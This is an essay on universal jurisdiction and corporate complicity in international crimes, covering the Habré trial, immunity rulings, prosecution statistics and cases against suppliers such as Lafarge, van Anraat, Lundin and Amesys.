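Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, and his government arrested, tortured and killed political opponents and members of several ethnic groups. After his overthrow he fled to Senegal, where he lived for almost ten years without facing charges. The arrest of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in London in 1998 encouraged Habré's victims to seek a trial in Senegal, but no court convicted him until 2016. Few lawyers doubted that international law allowed Senegal to try him, so the delay came from the other requirements of a prosecution.

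### A complaint and a law

According to the Federal Judicial Center, which does research and training for US courts, a state needs a legal basis to formally start a case, typically a statute of its own. It then files an indictment, issues an arrest warrant and detains the suspect if it can. Many cases begin earlier, when victims or a human rights group take a complaint to a prosecutor or an investigating judge. Seven Chadians and a victims' association did this in Senegal in January 2000, as Langer and Eason recount in *The Quiet Expansion of Universal Jurisdiction* (2019).

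By July they had lost, because an appeals court ruled that Senegal's code of criminal procedure did not give its courts universal jurisdiction. Senegal had joined the torture convention but had not passed the law on jurisdiction that the convention requires. Other countries created universal jurisdiction when they wrote the crimes in the Rome Statute into their own law, and Langer and Eason think these laws helped to make cases more common.

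Officials can also open a case themselves. Immigration officers sometimes read an asylum application that describes the applicant's part in a crime, and refugees sometimes recognise the people they fled from. One Belgian case began when a Rwandan spotted a suspect in a Brussels grocery store. German prosecutors run "structural investigations", collecting evidence about a whole conflict, such as the Syrian civil war, before they have a particular suspect.

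### Suspects abroad, reluctant prosecutors and other courts

Many countries will not try a suspect who is abroad, and some will not even investigate one. South Africa's law requires the suspect's presence for a trial. In a 2014 case about Zimbabwean police officers accused of torturing opposition members, its Constitutional Court held that South African police could still investigate suspects who were abroad.

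Argentina also investigates people who have never set foot there. Since 2010 Judge María Servini de Cubría in Buenos Aires has investigated crimes committed in Spain during its civil war and the Franco dictatorship. She ordered the arrest of 24 people in 2013 and 2014, but Spanish courts refused to extradite them because Spain's time limit for prosecuting the crimes had passed. Her requests apparently led Spanish courts to allow several mass graves to be opened, so an investigation can have results without a defendant. A few states go further and try suspects in their absence, as Belgium did in 2025 when a court convicted a former senior member of the Islamic State (ISIS) of genocide.

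Langer (2015), in *Universal Jurisdiction is Not Disappearing*, describes two ideas of a state's role in these cases. As a "global enforcer", the state helps to punish atrocities wherever they happen. Under the "no safe haven" idea, it only denies perpetrators shelter on its territory. Langer finds that the second idea has gained ground in both legislation and prosecutions, though the first survives. Of the defendants tried under universal jurisdiction up to 2017, 65 per cent had applied for asylum in the country that tried them.

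The suspect's presence still doesn't guarantee a case, because in most countries a public prosecutor decides whether to go ahead. How much discretion prosecutors have varies from state to state, according to the legal scholar A. Adanan, quoted in *Comparing Universal Jurisdiction in Europe and in Latin America*. In the Zimbabwean case, South African officials took more than a year to reply to the complaint, then declined to act on it, saying that an investigation would be impractical and legally questionable. The Constitutional Court eventually ordered them to investigate.

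A complaint in Buenos Aires about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, has had a similar history. Lawyers filed it in August 2022, and a prosecutor dismissed it because of reports of a similar complaint in Türkiye. Argentina's highest criminal court ordered an investigation in July 2024, but a lower court refused to open one. The highest court repeated its order in June 2025.

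Prosecutors and judges may also defer to a state with a closer link to the crime. In the 2002 case between Congo and Belgium, Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal wrote that a state should first offer the case to the suspect's own country. The South African court accepted a version of this rule but thought Zimbabwe's police were very unlikely to investigate senior figures vigorously.

If a judge defers to other courts without checking whether any of them can try the suspect, the suspect may not be tried anywhere. In October 2025 an Argentine judge dismissed a case against Álvaro Uribe, a former president of Colombia, over the army's killing of thousands of civilians whom it passed off as guerrillas. The judge relied on the International Criminal Court's decision to close its preliminary examination of Colombia. But Colombia's special tribunal for the conflict cannot try former presidents,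 so the closure did not mean that another court would hear the case. The victims have appealed.

### Immunity

Habré's victims filed another complaint in Belgium in November 2000. In September 2005 a Belgian judge issued a warrant for his arrest and asked Senegal to extradite him. Two months later the Senegalese appeals court refused to deal with the request, this time on the ground that it had no jurisdiction over a former head of state's official acts.

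International law recognises two kinds of immunity from foreign criminal courts. Personal immunity protects a few of the highest office-holders, such as presidents and foreign ministers, from any prosecution, but only while they hold office. Functional immunity protects anyone who acted on behalf of a state. It covers only official acts, but it continues after the person leaves office.

Pinochet had given up the presidency in 1990, so only functional immunity could protect him. British police had arrested him because a Spanish judge, Baltasar Garzón, wanted him extradited to Spain. In March 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by six to one that he could face extradition on some of the torture charges. The judges gave different reasons, but a central one was that the torture convention defines torture as a crime involving officials, so giving officials immunity for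 it would leave almost nobody to prosecute.

The ruling covered only torture from late 1988 onwards, by which time torture abroad had become a crime in British law and Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the convention. Most of the charges concerned earlier years. The British home secretary then decided that Pinochet was too ill to stand trial and let him fly home in March 2000. He died in 2006 without having been convicted.

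In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued a warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then Congo's foreign minister, over speeches that allegedly incited violence against Tutsis. Congo challenged the warrant at the International Court of Justice in the *Arrest Warrant* case. The Court ruled in February 2002 that a serving foreign minister has complete immunity from foreign criminal courts, even on charges of war crimes or crimes against humanity, and ordered Belgium to cancel the warrant. It did not decide whether Belgium had universal jurisdiction, because Congo had dropped its challenge to that jurisdiction. Lawyers who cite the case on universal jurisdiction are quoting the judges' separate opinions.

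The judgment left functional immunity less clear. It said that a foreign court could try a former minister for private acts committed while in office, but it did not say whether an atrocity could ever count as an official act.

France's highest court ruled on both kinds of immunity on the same day in July 2025, according to TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026). In the case of Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank charged with complicity in crimes against humanity, the court held that functional immunity does not apply to international crimes. It also cancelled a warrant for Bashar al-Assad over chemical attacks in 2013, because French judges had issued it while he was still Syria's president. Assad had since lost power, so the judges issued a new warrant that month. The same reasoning makes it hard to defend the warrants that Turkish authorities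 issued in 2025 for Benjamin Netanyahu while he was Israel's prime minister.

The French court's view of functional immunity matches the International Law Commission's 2022 draft articles on immunity and rulings in Britain, Switzerland and Germany. Most of these decisions come from Europe, so they are limited evidence of worldwide custom. But they make the Senegalese court's reasoning in 2005 look wrong, because Habré had been out of office for fifteen years. The private operator of a rogue AI would have no immunity of either kind, though an official who ran one for a government might.

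### Why Belgium and Spain narrowed their laws

A Belgian law of 1993, widened in 1999, let the country's courts hear cases about atrocities committed anywhere, and let victims start an investigation without a prosecutor's agreement. Four Rwandans living in Belgium were convicted under it in 2001. The law also led to complaints against leaders of friendly states, including Israel's prime minister, Ariel Sharon. Kontorovich lists the Sharon case among the high-profile examples of universal jurisdiction.

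In 2003 Iraqi complainants in Belgium accused former US president George H. W. Bush and other Americans of war crimes in the 1991 Gulf War. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, threatened to withhold money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels. That August Belgium replaced its universal jurisdiction law with one that generally required the suspect or the victim to be Belgian or live in Belgium, unless a treaty obliged it to prosecute.

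Spain's courts had opened cases against officials from several countries, including Israel, China and the United States. In 2009 parliament limited them to cases with a Spanish victim, a suspect in Spain or some other relevant link. It narrowed the law again in 2014, after judges had ordered the arrest of former Chinese leaders over repression in Tibet. For genocide and crimes against humanity, the suspect must now normally be Spanish or live in Spain. Ethics & International Affairs (2017) reports that several cases against Chinese officials collapsed after persistent pressure from China.

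Both countries changed their laws under pressure from powerful governments, not because a court had found universal jurisdiction unlawful. Langer and Eason found that new cases dropped sharply in both countries but that the worldwide total hardly changed, although many scholars took the reforms as a sign that the doctrine was dying. Even at its busiest, Belgium had received fewer complaints than France or Germany, and Argentina and the Nordic countries took up some of the cases that Spain would no longer hear.

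### *Belgium v. Senegal* and the trial in Dakar

The Belgian case against Habré survived the 2003 reform because some of the complainants were Belgian citizens. Senegal still would not hand him over and referred the matter to the African Union. The UN Committee against Torture found that Senegal was breaking the Convention against Torture, and in July 2006 the African Union's leaders told Senegal to try Habré "on behalf of Africa". Many African governments had come to see European prosecutions of Africans as neo-colonial interference, so they preferred a trial in Africa to one in Brussels.

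In 2007 Senegal gave its courts universal jurisdiction over atrocities, but it then said it could not afford to try Habré. In 2010 it agreed a budget of €8.6 million with foreign donors. That November a court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, held that Senegal could not apply its new laws to acts from the 1980s, and that only a special court with an international character could try Habré.

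Belgium had sued Senegal at the International Court of Justice in 2009. In July 2012 the judges found that Senegal had failed to hold a prompt preliminary inquiry or to put the case to its prosecutors. They rejected lack of money as an excuse and ordered Senegal to submit the case without further delay if it did not extradite Habré.

Four days later Senegal and the African Union agreed to create the Extraordinary African Chambers, a special court within the Senegalese system. Its statute ruled out official position as a defence. On 30 May 2016 two judges from Senegal and one from Burkina Faso convicted Habré of crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture, and sentenced him to life in prison. An appeals chamber upheld most of the convictions in April 2017 and ordered him to pay his victims 82.29 billion West African francs, about €123 million. He died in 2021 while serving his sentence.

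Langer and Eason call it the first completed universal jurisdiction trial for such crimes outside Europe, Israel and the richer Commonwealth countries. The trial required a lawsuit by Belgium, approval from the African Union and money from donors, so it was hardly one state deciding alone to act for humanity.

The prosecution also had better evidence than most. In 2001 Human Rights Watch researchers found the files of Habré's political police in an abandoned building in Chad, and Chad's government later let investigators in. A prosecutor usually has to get foreign evidence through formal requests between courts, which the other government can ignore. Spain has ignored or refused several of Servini's requests.

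Phones and social media have made evidence easier to collect. Prosecutors in Finland and Sweden have used pictures and videos found online, some posted by the perpetrators. German prosecutors have analysed about 28,000 photographs of people tortured to death in Syrian prisons, which a military photographer known as Caesar had smuggled out. Sweden, France, Belgium and the Netherlands formed a joint team to investigate crimes against the Yazidis, a religious minority whom ISIS persecuted in Iraq and Syria. Civil society organisations still collect much of the evidence, and TRIAL International reports that they were involved in at least 70 of the cases open in 2025.

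### Counting piracy prosecutions

Piracy is the easiest universal crime to count because maritime organisations keep good records of attacks. *An Empirical Examination of Universal Jurisdiction for Piracy* (2010), by Eugene Kontorovich and Steven Art, used such records to calculate the share of reported attacks on the high seas that led to a universal jurisdiction prosecution. According to Kontorovich's later summary, the share was below 1 per cent from 1998 to 2007. It rose after Somali piracy surged in 2008 but stayed below 4 per cent, even though the pirates were politically powerless and an international fleet was hunting them.

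In *The Tragedy of Universal Jurisdiction*, Bellish gives the study's totals for 1998 to 2009 as 14 universal jurisdiction prosecutions for 1,063 attacks, or about 1.3 per cent. He infers that states are over 75 times more likely to prosecute when they have a stake in the case. That doesn't follow from there being about 76 attacks for every such prosecution, because the comparison also requires knowing how often states with a stake prosecuted.

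The later count in *The Emergence of "Universal Jurisdiction" in Response to Somali Piracy* (Garrod, 2019) is very different, with 23 states prosecuting 1,248 suspects over the ten years from 2006. It is not directly comparable with the earlier count, because it covers people rather than attacks and includes every prosecution, whatever its legal basis. The states that had sent warships tried 22 per cent of the suspects, in cases where pirates had harmed those states' ships, citizens or companies. States in the region tried the rest. Somalia, the suspects' home country, accounted for 43 per cent of the regional prosecutions, or about a third of the world total.

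The other regional prosecutions took place in states that had a close connection to the case or had agreed to try captives for the navies that seized them, in return for money and other benefits. Garrod concludes that universal jurisdiction over pirates, in the usual sense, does not exist in customary international law. On this view, states may prosecute only if they or a partner have a close link to the attack, although they don't have to prove the link in court. Garrod thinks the Security Council was wrong to recognise universal jurisdiction over piracy in 2011, and that it relied on scholars who never checked how states acted in practice.

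The figures are a useful corrective, but they don't establish so strong a conclusion. A state that accepts captives for a fee may have no connection to the attack, and the navy that delivers them may have none beyond the arrest. Neither accepting captives nor arresting them is an ordinary ground of jurisdiction. Garrod has to treat the trial as something one state does on another's behalf. But the courts and governments involved have increasingly said that they were using universal jurisdiction, and such statements also count as evidence of customary law.

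### Counting atrocity trials

Researchers start from complaints because nobody knows how many acts of torture or war crimes happen each year. In a 2011 study, Langer found 1,051 complaints or official inquiries between the Eichmann case and June 2010, counting one for each suspect. Only 32 led to a completed trial, and all but eight of those trials concerned Nazis, Rwandans or people from the former Yugoslavia.

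Langer and Eason's update runs to the end of 2017. They searched court decisions, legal databases, news reports and the websites of human rights groups. They counted a case if at least one of the alleged crimes had no link to the prosecuting state through territory, nationality or national interest when it was committed. A case still counted if the suspect later moved to that state. They left out piracy, civil suits and cases against companies.

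| Period | New complaints and official inquiries | Completed trials |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1988 | 286 | 1 |
| 1988–1997 | 342 | 8 |
| 1998–2007 | 503 | 18 |
| 2008–2017 | 815 | 34 |

The growth in complaints is weaker than it looks. About 300 of those in the last decade come from a single German investigation into Syria, a number the researchers estimated from reports sent to the federal prosecutor. Without them, the total would be about 515, hardly more than in the decade before. The trial figures are more reliable, because trials are usually public and the update found no earlier trials that the original survey had missed. Sweden held nine of the 34 trials in the last decade, and Finland and Germany held five each. Only about 3 per cent of all the recorded complaints and inquiries have ended in a verdict.

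Garrod disputes these cases too, arguing that they all rest on treaties that oblige states to extradite or prosecute. Langer and Eason reply with the case of Adolfo Scilingo, a former Argentine naval officer. Spain convicted him for 30 killings, although there was no evidence that any of the victims was Spanish. Spain's supreme court relied on crimes against humanity under customary law, and no treaty on them existed at the time. The case refutes the claim that every trial depended on a treaty, though one case can't show a widespread practice.

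The most recent figures come from TRIAL International, a Swiss-based group that publishes a yearly review with other organisations. It counted 34 new cases and 23 convictions in 2025, with prosecutions in 20 countries. Unlike Langer and Eason's totals, these include cases in which the suspect or the victim was a citizen of the prosecuting state, and leave out complaints that never led to an official investigation.

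The number of open cases is uncertain. The review refers to more than 160 matters, but its press release gives 86 in TRIAL International's version, *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026), and 91 in FIDH's version, *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026). The release also states that the figures are rising every year, but new cases and convictions have not, since ECCHR's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2025* (2025) gave 36 new cases and 27 convictions for 2024.

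Several of the 2025 verdicts were the first of their kind. A Finnish court gave a Russian citizen a life sentence for war crimes in eastern Ukraine in 2014, the first universal jurisdiction conviction from that conflict. A Paris court convicted Roger Lumbala, a former rebel leader and minister in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of complicity in crimes against humanity during the war of 1998 to 2003. German courts sentenced a Syrian doctor and a member of a pro-government Syrian militia to life in prison. A Swedish appeals court upheld the world's first conviction for genocide by transferring children from one group to another, but the defendant was Swedish, so the court did not need universal jurisdiction. The Brussels Times' *European courts expand reach with universal jurisdiction over war crimes, genocide* (2026) also mentions the first convictions in France and the Netherlands for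 core crimes against Yazidis.

### Who pays and who benefits

Kontorovich attributes the low numbers to the same imbalance that discouraged piracy trials in earlier centuries, in which one state pays for a trial and every country benefits. The prosecuting state may also anger a foreign government, so each state has a reason to wait for another to act. Bellish compares this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding a cow while all of them bear the damage. With universal jurisdiction, states share the benefits rather than the damage, so they bring too few prosecutions.

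The navies off Somalia behaved as this theory predicts. They stopped many attacks but often let the pirates go, a practice known as "catch and release". Kontorovich discussed the problem in *"A Guantánamo on the Sea"* (2010), and his later article lists the difficulties governments cited. Most of the evidence was in other countries, foreign witnesses were hard to reach and could not be forced to testify, and trials needed interpreters. These difficulties deterred governments even when they already had the pirates in custody. A survey of 33 officials working on piracy found that the first question after an attack was still whether anyone wanted to prosecute, and that the answer was often no.

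The same reluctance appears in a nineteenth-century case in which a Royal Navy captain named Trotter caught a crew that had robbed an American ship. Britain sent the men to the United States instead of trying them itself. Their lawyer found it so odd for a British officer to chase pirates for America that he speculated about Trotter's "mysterious" motives.

Kontorovich finds that most universal jurisdiction cases involve some domestic interest, as we would expect if states prosecute only when they have something to gain. A shipping company may register its ships in another country to save money, and universal jurisdiction lets the company's home country prosecute an attack on them. Nearly all recent convictions in the atrocity cases were of migrants and asylum seekers in Western Europe. Human rights law often forbids sending them home if they would face serious harm there, so a government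 that does not want to shelter a war criminal may have to hold a trial.

Langer and Eason describe the same defendants as Kontorovich, so the disagreement is partly about what to call these cases. A suspect's arrival years after the crime gives a country a practical reason to prosecute, but it is not an ordinary ground of jurisdiction, so the country still needs universal jurisdiction or a treaty to try the suspect. Kontorovich explains persuasively why states use universal jurisdiction, but his evidence does not show that the power is unnecessary.

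Langer and Eason think cases have become more frequent because the costs have fallen. Several governments have set up specialised police and prosecution units, which learn from each case, and digital evidence is cheaper to collect. The wars in Syria and Iraq also brought many victims, witnesses and suspects to Europe, and Ahdab's *The Rebirth of Universal Jurisdiction* treats the Syrian war as a main cause of the recent growth. These causes are plausible, but the studies don't separate their effects. The number of trials could fall if fewer refugees arrive.

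The expansion was quiet because most of the defendants were minor figures whose governments were too weak to protect them or did not want to. TRIAL International concedes that universal jurisdiction has rarely reached senior leaders, members of Western armies or business people. If the operator of a rogue AI settled in a country the AI had never harmed, that country would probably be more willing to try a lone programmer whom no government defended than an executive of a large American or Chinese AI company.

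## When suppliers, financiers and companies answer for others' crimes

A person who supplies the poison for a mass killing can be guilty of it even if they were nowhere near. Lawyers call this complicity, and for suppliers it usually takes the form of aiding and abetting. A prosecutor must prove that somebody else committed the crime, that the accused's help made a real difference to it, and that the accused had the required state of mind. Cases against sellers and financiers mostly depend on state of mind, because business people tend to want the customer's money and be indifferent to any crimes the customer commits.

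### Knowledge, purpose and "specific direction"

The Yugoslavia tribunal's *Furundžija* judgment of 1998, known for its remarks on who may try torturers, also sets out a test for when someone who helps with a crime is guilty. Anto Furundžija, who commanded a Bosnian Croat military police unit, had questioned a woman while another man raped her. The judges convicted him as an accomplice to the rape, among other crimes. They held that a helper must give practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the crime, and must know that it assists the crime. The helper does not have to want the crime to happen or know exactly which crime the perpetrator has in mind. It is enough that the helper realises the perpetrator will probably commit one of several crimes, and the perpetrator then commits one of them.

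Help can count as "substantial" even if the crime would have succeeded without it, so a supplier gains little by arguing that a competitor would have filled the order.

The Rome Statute, adopted in the same year, sets a stricter test for the helper's state of mind. Under Article 25(3)(c), a helper is guilty only if the help was "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime". Some scholars think a person who deliberately helps, knowing what will follow, has that purpose. The International Criminal Court took a narrower view in 2016, when it convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba and four associates over bribing witnesses. The trial judges wrote that a helper must aim to facilitate the offence, and that knowing the help will assist it is not enough.

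Prosecutors can also use Article 25(3)(d), which covers any intentional contribution to a crime by a group with a common purpose. It is enough that the contributor knew the group intended to commit the crime. In 2014 the court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, on this basis for helping to arm the men who attacked the village of Bogoro. A supplier who would be acquitted under the purpose test might therefore still be guilty if the customer was an organised criminal group.

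Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal later disagreed about what conduct makes a helper guilty. In February 2013 its appeals chamber acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a former head of the Yugoslav army, whom a trial court had sentenced to 27 years. Perišić had sent officers, weapons and fuel to the Bosnian Serb forces that besieged Sarajevo and carried out the Srebrenica massacre. The appeal judges held that a helper's assistance must be "specifically directed" at the crimes, and that this needs explicit proof when the helper was far from the scene. They found that Perišić had supported a war effort that included lawful fighting, not the crimes.

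Other judges soon rejected the requirement. In September 2013 the Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to apply it to Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, and upheld his 50-year sentence for supplying and otherwise helping rebels in Sierra Leone. In January 2014, in *Šainović*, a different bench of the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber reviewed the precedents and concluded that *Perišić* had been wrong, because specific direction was not part of the customary law on aiding and abetting. The tribunal followed *Šainović* in later judgments but refused to reopen the case against Perišić.

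*Šainović* has the better reading of the precedents, but *Perišić* addressed a real problem. Governments routinely arm foreign forces, and some of those forces commit crimes. If knowledge and a substantial effect are enough, many defence ministers are at risk of criminal liability. Requiring specific direction protects them, but mostly by treating the helper's purpose as part of the helper's conduct.

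Suppose a company sells a foreign police force a system for locating mobile phones. The police use it to find kidnappers and missing hikers. Two years later, the sales manager reads credible reports that one police unit also uses it to find dissidents and then tortures them. The manager keeps the system running because the contract is valuable.

Under *Furundžija*, the manager could be guilty of aiding torture from the day he learned about it, if the system made a substantial difference to the crimes. The original sale would not count, because he did not know about the torture then. Under *Perišić*, he would probably be acquitted, since he provided a general policing tool with many lawful uses. A feature the company had built to flag dissidents would weaken this defence. Under Article 25(3)(c), the prosecution would have to show that he meant to make the torture easier, and his interest in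 the money would not prove that he did. Under Article 25(3)(d), he could be guilty if the unit was a group with a common criminal purpose and he knew what it intended.

If the manager had never seen the reports, he would be innocent under every version. If he had suspected the truth and made sure not to read them, the answer would depend on whether the court treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

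The Rome Statute's tests bind the International Criminal Court, not national courts. Nearly all the cases against suppliers have been in national courts, which mostly apply their own law on accomplices.

### Gas for the camps and chemicals for Iraq

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that distributed the pesticide Zyklon B. Armies and camps used the gas legitimately to kill lice, but the SS also used it to murder people at Auschwitz. The court's legal adviser told its members they had to be sure that Allied nationals had died from Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew its purpose. The court sentenced the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician who had no influence over the sales. The court had jurisdiction on ordinary grounds, because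 Britain was governing that part of Germany and the charge was confined to Allied victims.

Two years later an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted directors of the chemical company IG Farben on charges involving the same gas. IG Farben part-owned Degesch, the company that controlled Zyklon B, and some of its directors sat on Degesch's supervisory board. The judges accepted that Degesch had supplied large amounts of the gas to the SS, but held that neither the volume nor the delivery to concentration camps proved that the directors knew about the murders, since crowded camps needed a lot of pesticide. Tesch's case was different because a former employee testified to having read a report in which Tesch described talks about gassing Jews. When a product has an innocent use, large orders from a suspicious customer may not be enough to prove that the supplier knew about the crime.

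Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical is used in textile dyes, and van Anraat said he thought Iraq wanted it for that purpose. Iraq made it into mustard gas and used it against Iranians and Kurds. Dutch courts did not believe van Anraat and convicted him of complicity in war crimes. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution could not prove he knew that Iraq's leaders meant to destroy the Kurds as a group. An appeals court sentenced him to 17 years in 2007. The Dutch Supreme Court cut the sentence by six months in 2009 because the case had taken too long, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint in 2010. His Dutch nationality was enough by itself to link the Netherlands to the case.

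The two verdicts on van Anraat show that what a helper must have known depends on which crime he is accused of aiding. Knowing that a customer makes chemical weapons is enough for complicity in gassing people, but it does not establish knowledge of the special intent that makes killing genocide.

### Lafarge's payments in Syria

The French company Lafarge owned a cement factory at Jalabiya in northern Syria. After the civil war reached the area in 2012, Lafarge paid armed groups, including ISIS, so that the factory could keep operating. Investigating judges charged the company in 2018 with financing terrorism and with complicity in crimes against humanity.

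The Paris Court of Appeal struck out the complicity charge in 2019, reasoning that the payments had a commercial purpose and that Lafarge had not meant to take part in atrocities. According to TRIAL International's *Lafarge SA, Bruno Lafont and others*, France's highest court reversed this in September 2021. It held that knowingly transferring millions of dollars to an organisation that is criminal by nature satisfies the mental element, whatever the payer's motive. It added that a stricter rule would leave many accomplices unpunished, although crimes against humanity depend on having many accomplices. The court essentially applied the knowledge test from *Furundžija* to a company with an ordinary business motive.

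The 2021 ruling, which the same court confirmed in January 2024, decided only that the charge could stand. No court has yet convicted Lafarge of complicity in crimes against humanity. On 13 April 2026, a French court convicted the company of financing terrorism and breaching sanctions in 2013 and 2014. Dumont (2026), in *The Lafarge Judgement's Influence on International Criminal Law*, thinks this was the first time a French court had convicted a company of financing terrorist organisations.

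The court fined Lafarge €1.125 million, the maximum, and convicted eight individuals. It sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison, finding that he had "approved the principle of doing business with terrorist entities" (quoted in *War and business*). *An unprecedented verdict* (Kiefer and Lavite, 2026), written for two of the organisations that brought the original complaint, puts the payments at €5.5 million. Lafont's lawyers said he would appeal (The National, 2026). Holcim, which merged with Lafarge in 2015, maintains that it did not know about the dealings in Syria. The complicity investigation was still open in April 2026.

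The financing charge was easier to prove because the offence is complete once someone provides money knowing that the recipient means to use it for terrorism. Prosecutors do not have to connect a payment to a particular killing or prove that an attack took place. Making the assistance a crime in its own right avoids most of the difficulties of complicity. The United States used a similar law in 2022, when Lafarge pleaded guilty to conspiring to provide material support to terrorist organisations and agreed to pay $778 million, hundreds of times the French fine.

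TRIAL International records both universal jurisdiction and the suspects' nationality as grounds for the French courts' jurisdiction. The case would look much the same without universal jurisdiction, because the company and its top executives were French and TRIAL International lists both France and Syria as places where the alleged crimes took place. The defendants from Norway, Jordan and Syria faced only the financing charge.

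### Lundin and the oilfield in Sudan

Prosecutors accuse Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, former executives of the Swedish company Lundin Oil, of helping to cause war crimes in what is now South Sudan. They allege that the two men asked Sudan's government to make its army responsible for security at an exploration field there, according to Arab News' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs* (2026). The army and allied militias then attacked civilians in the area. Prosecutors argue that the company knew securing the field would require seizing the land by force, ThePrint reports. Both men deny the charges.

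Swedish prosecutors brought the case in 2021, alleging that the two men had understood how the army would fight, or had at least been indifferent to it. Swedish law can treat such indifference as intent, so prosecutors could convict the executives by proving less than *Furundžija* requires.

American judges reached the opposite result in a civil suit over the same war. Sudanese victims sued Talisman Energy, a Canadian company with a stake in nearby oilfields, for aiding the government's attacks. In 2009 the Second Circuit adopted the purpose test, citing the Rome Statute, and ruled for Talisman. The victims had no evidence that Talisman wanted the attacks to happen, even if it knew what the army was doing.

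Lundin is Swedish, but Schneiter is Swiss and does not live in Sweden. In 2022 Sweden's Supreme Court rejected his challenge to its courts' jurisdiction. The court required some connection with Sweden and found one in his work for a Swedish company. The lawyer Santio Daniel likewise explains in *Lundin Oil Case* (Chang, 2026) that Sweden may hear the case because the alleged crimes are grave and the link to Sweden is sufficient. Schneiter is the clearest example of universal jurisdiction among the executives in these cases, but even his case required a link to Sweden.

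The trial, the longest in Swedish history, ran from September 2023 to 28 May 2026. Prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter. The court had planned to give judgment on 3 December 2026 but postponed it to 17 February 2027 because the judges needed more time to write it (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026).

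### Surveillance systems for Libya and Egypt

In 2007 the French company Amesys agreed to sell Libya a system called EAGLE, which intercepts and analyses communications. In 2011, during the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, security officers arrested and tortured people they had identified through their electronic messages. Five of them joined the French case in 2013. A sixth victim, who joined in 2015, had been identified, arrested and tortured in the same way in 2009. FIDH, the human rights federation that brought the complaint, says this suggests Libya was already using EAGLE by then. Documents from Gaddafi's security services show that officers tracked opponents through their email addresses.

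This is stronger evidence of a link between product and crime than prosecutors usually have. It is harder to establish what the company knew. FIDH says Amesys knew that Libya would use the equipment against the opposition. The company answers that it made the deal when France and other Western countries were rebuilding relations with Gaddafi, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*. That explains why the sale seemed respectable, but the managers could still have known how Libya treated dissidents.

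The case has moved slowly. The Paris prosecutor's office opposed it from the start, and an investigating judge opened it over that objection. According to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*, judges charged the company, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture in 2021, and an appeals court dropped the charges against the employees in 2022. A technical expert reported on EAGLE's capabilities in March 2025, and the judges closed their investigation on 18 September 2025. As of TRIAL International's 2026 review, they had not decided whether to send the case to trial.

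Nexa Technologies, the successor to Amesys, sold a system called Cerebro to Egypt in 2014. The complainants say Cerebro let the government track opponents through an email address or phone number, and French judges charged four managers and then the company in 2021. The Paris appeals court quashed the charges in December 2022, although VOA reported that it left the investigation open. The company says in *Nexa Technologies' response* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2024) that Cerebro recorded only which internet addresses were in contact, not what people wrote, and that French export officials had not refused the sale. An export licence would make it harder to show that a seller wanted the buyer's crimes to happen, though it does not prove that the seller was ignorant of them.

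FIDH based its complaint against Amesys on the UN torture convention and on the company's presence in France. TRIAL International classes the case as universal jurisdiction because the alleged torturers and their victims were Libyan and the torture took place in Libya. But the alleged accomplice was a French company with its registered office in France, so no foreign government had to extradite anyone.

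Complaints about companies that buy from abusers have fared worse. In 2021 campaigners and a Uyghur survivor filed a complaint in France accusing Inditex, Uniqlo and other clothing companies of concealing crimes against humanity by profiting from forced labour in Xinjiang. Prosecutors concluded that French courts had no jurisdiction, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the case in February 2025.

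### Whether a company can be the defendant

The International Criminal Court could not try Lafarge because Article 25(1) of the Rome Statute limits it to natural persons (human beings). France proposed including companies when states negotiated the treaty in 1998, but the proposal failed, partly because many legal systems did not then recognise corporate crime. This mattered because the court is supposed to step in when national courts fail to act, and courts in those countries could not have tried companies themselves.

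The Nuremberg trials of industrialists followed the same approach, prosecuting directors of IG Farben and Krupp but not the companies. An international court, the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, has since gone further, but only on the minor charge of contempt of court. Its appeal judges ruled in 2014 that a media company could face trial for contempt, and the tribunal convicted a newspaper's publishing company in 2016.

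Countries differ widely in how they hold companies liable. A law passed in 2004 allows France to prosecute companies for every crime in its code, including crimes against humanity. Dutch law also lets prosecutors charge companies. Germany has no corporate criminal liability and relies on administrative fines. Sweden does not try companies as ordinary defendants, but prosecutors in the Lundin case have asked the court to fine Orrön Energy, as Lundin is now called, and to confiscate about 2.4 billion kronor in profits.

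Under the International Law Commission's draft treaty on crimes against humanity, states would make companies liable where appropriate, but they could choose between criminal, civil and administrative penalties. Germany could therefore keep its present system.

Charging the company is practical because a multinational can pay compensation that its managers could not, and it will still exist when a manager has died or moved to a country that won't extradite. But prosecutors must still prove knowledge. French law holds a company responsible for what its governing bodies and representatives did on its behalf, so prosecutors have to find someone senior who knew. There may be no such person if only the engineer knew what the product could do and only the sales office knew who was buying it.

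### How American courts closed to victims

For thirty years the main way to hold companies responsible for abuses abroad was to sue them in the United States under the Alien Tort Statute, the 1789 law that the Filártiga family had used against a torturer. Victims did not have to persuade a prosecutor, and American courts could award large sums. Four Supreme Court decisions have since ended nearly all such suits.

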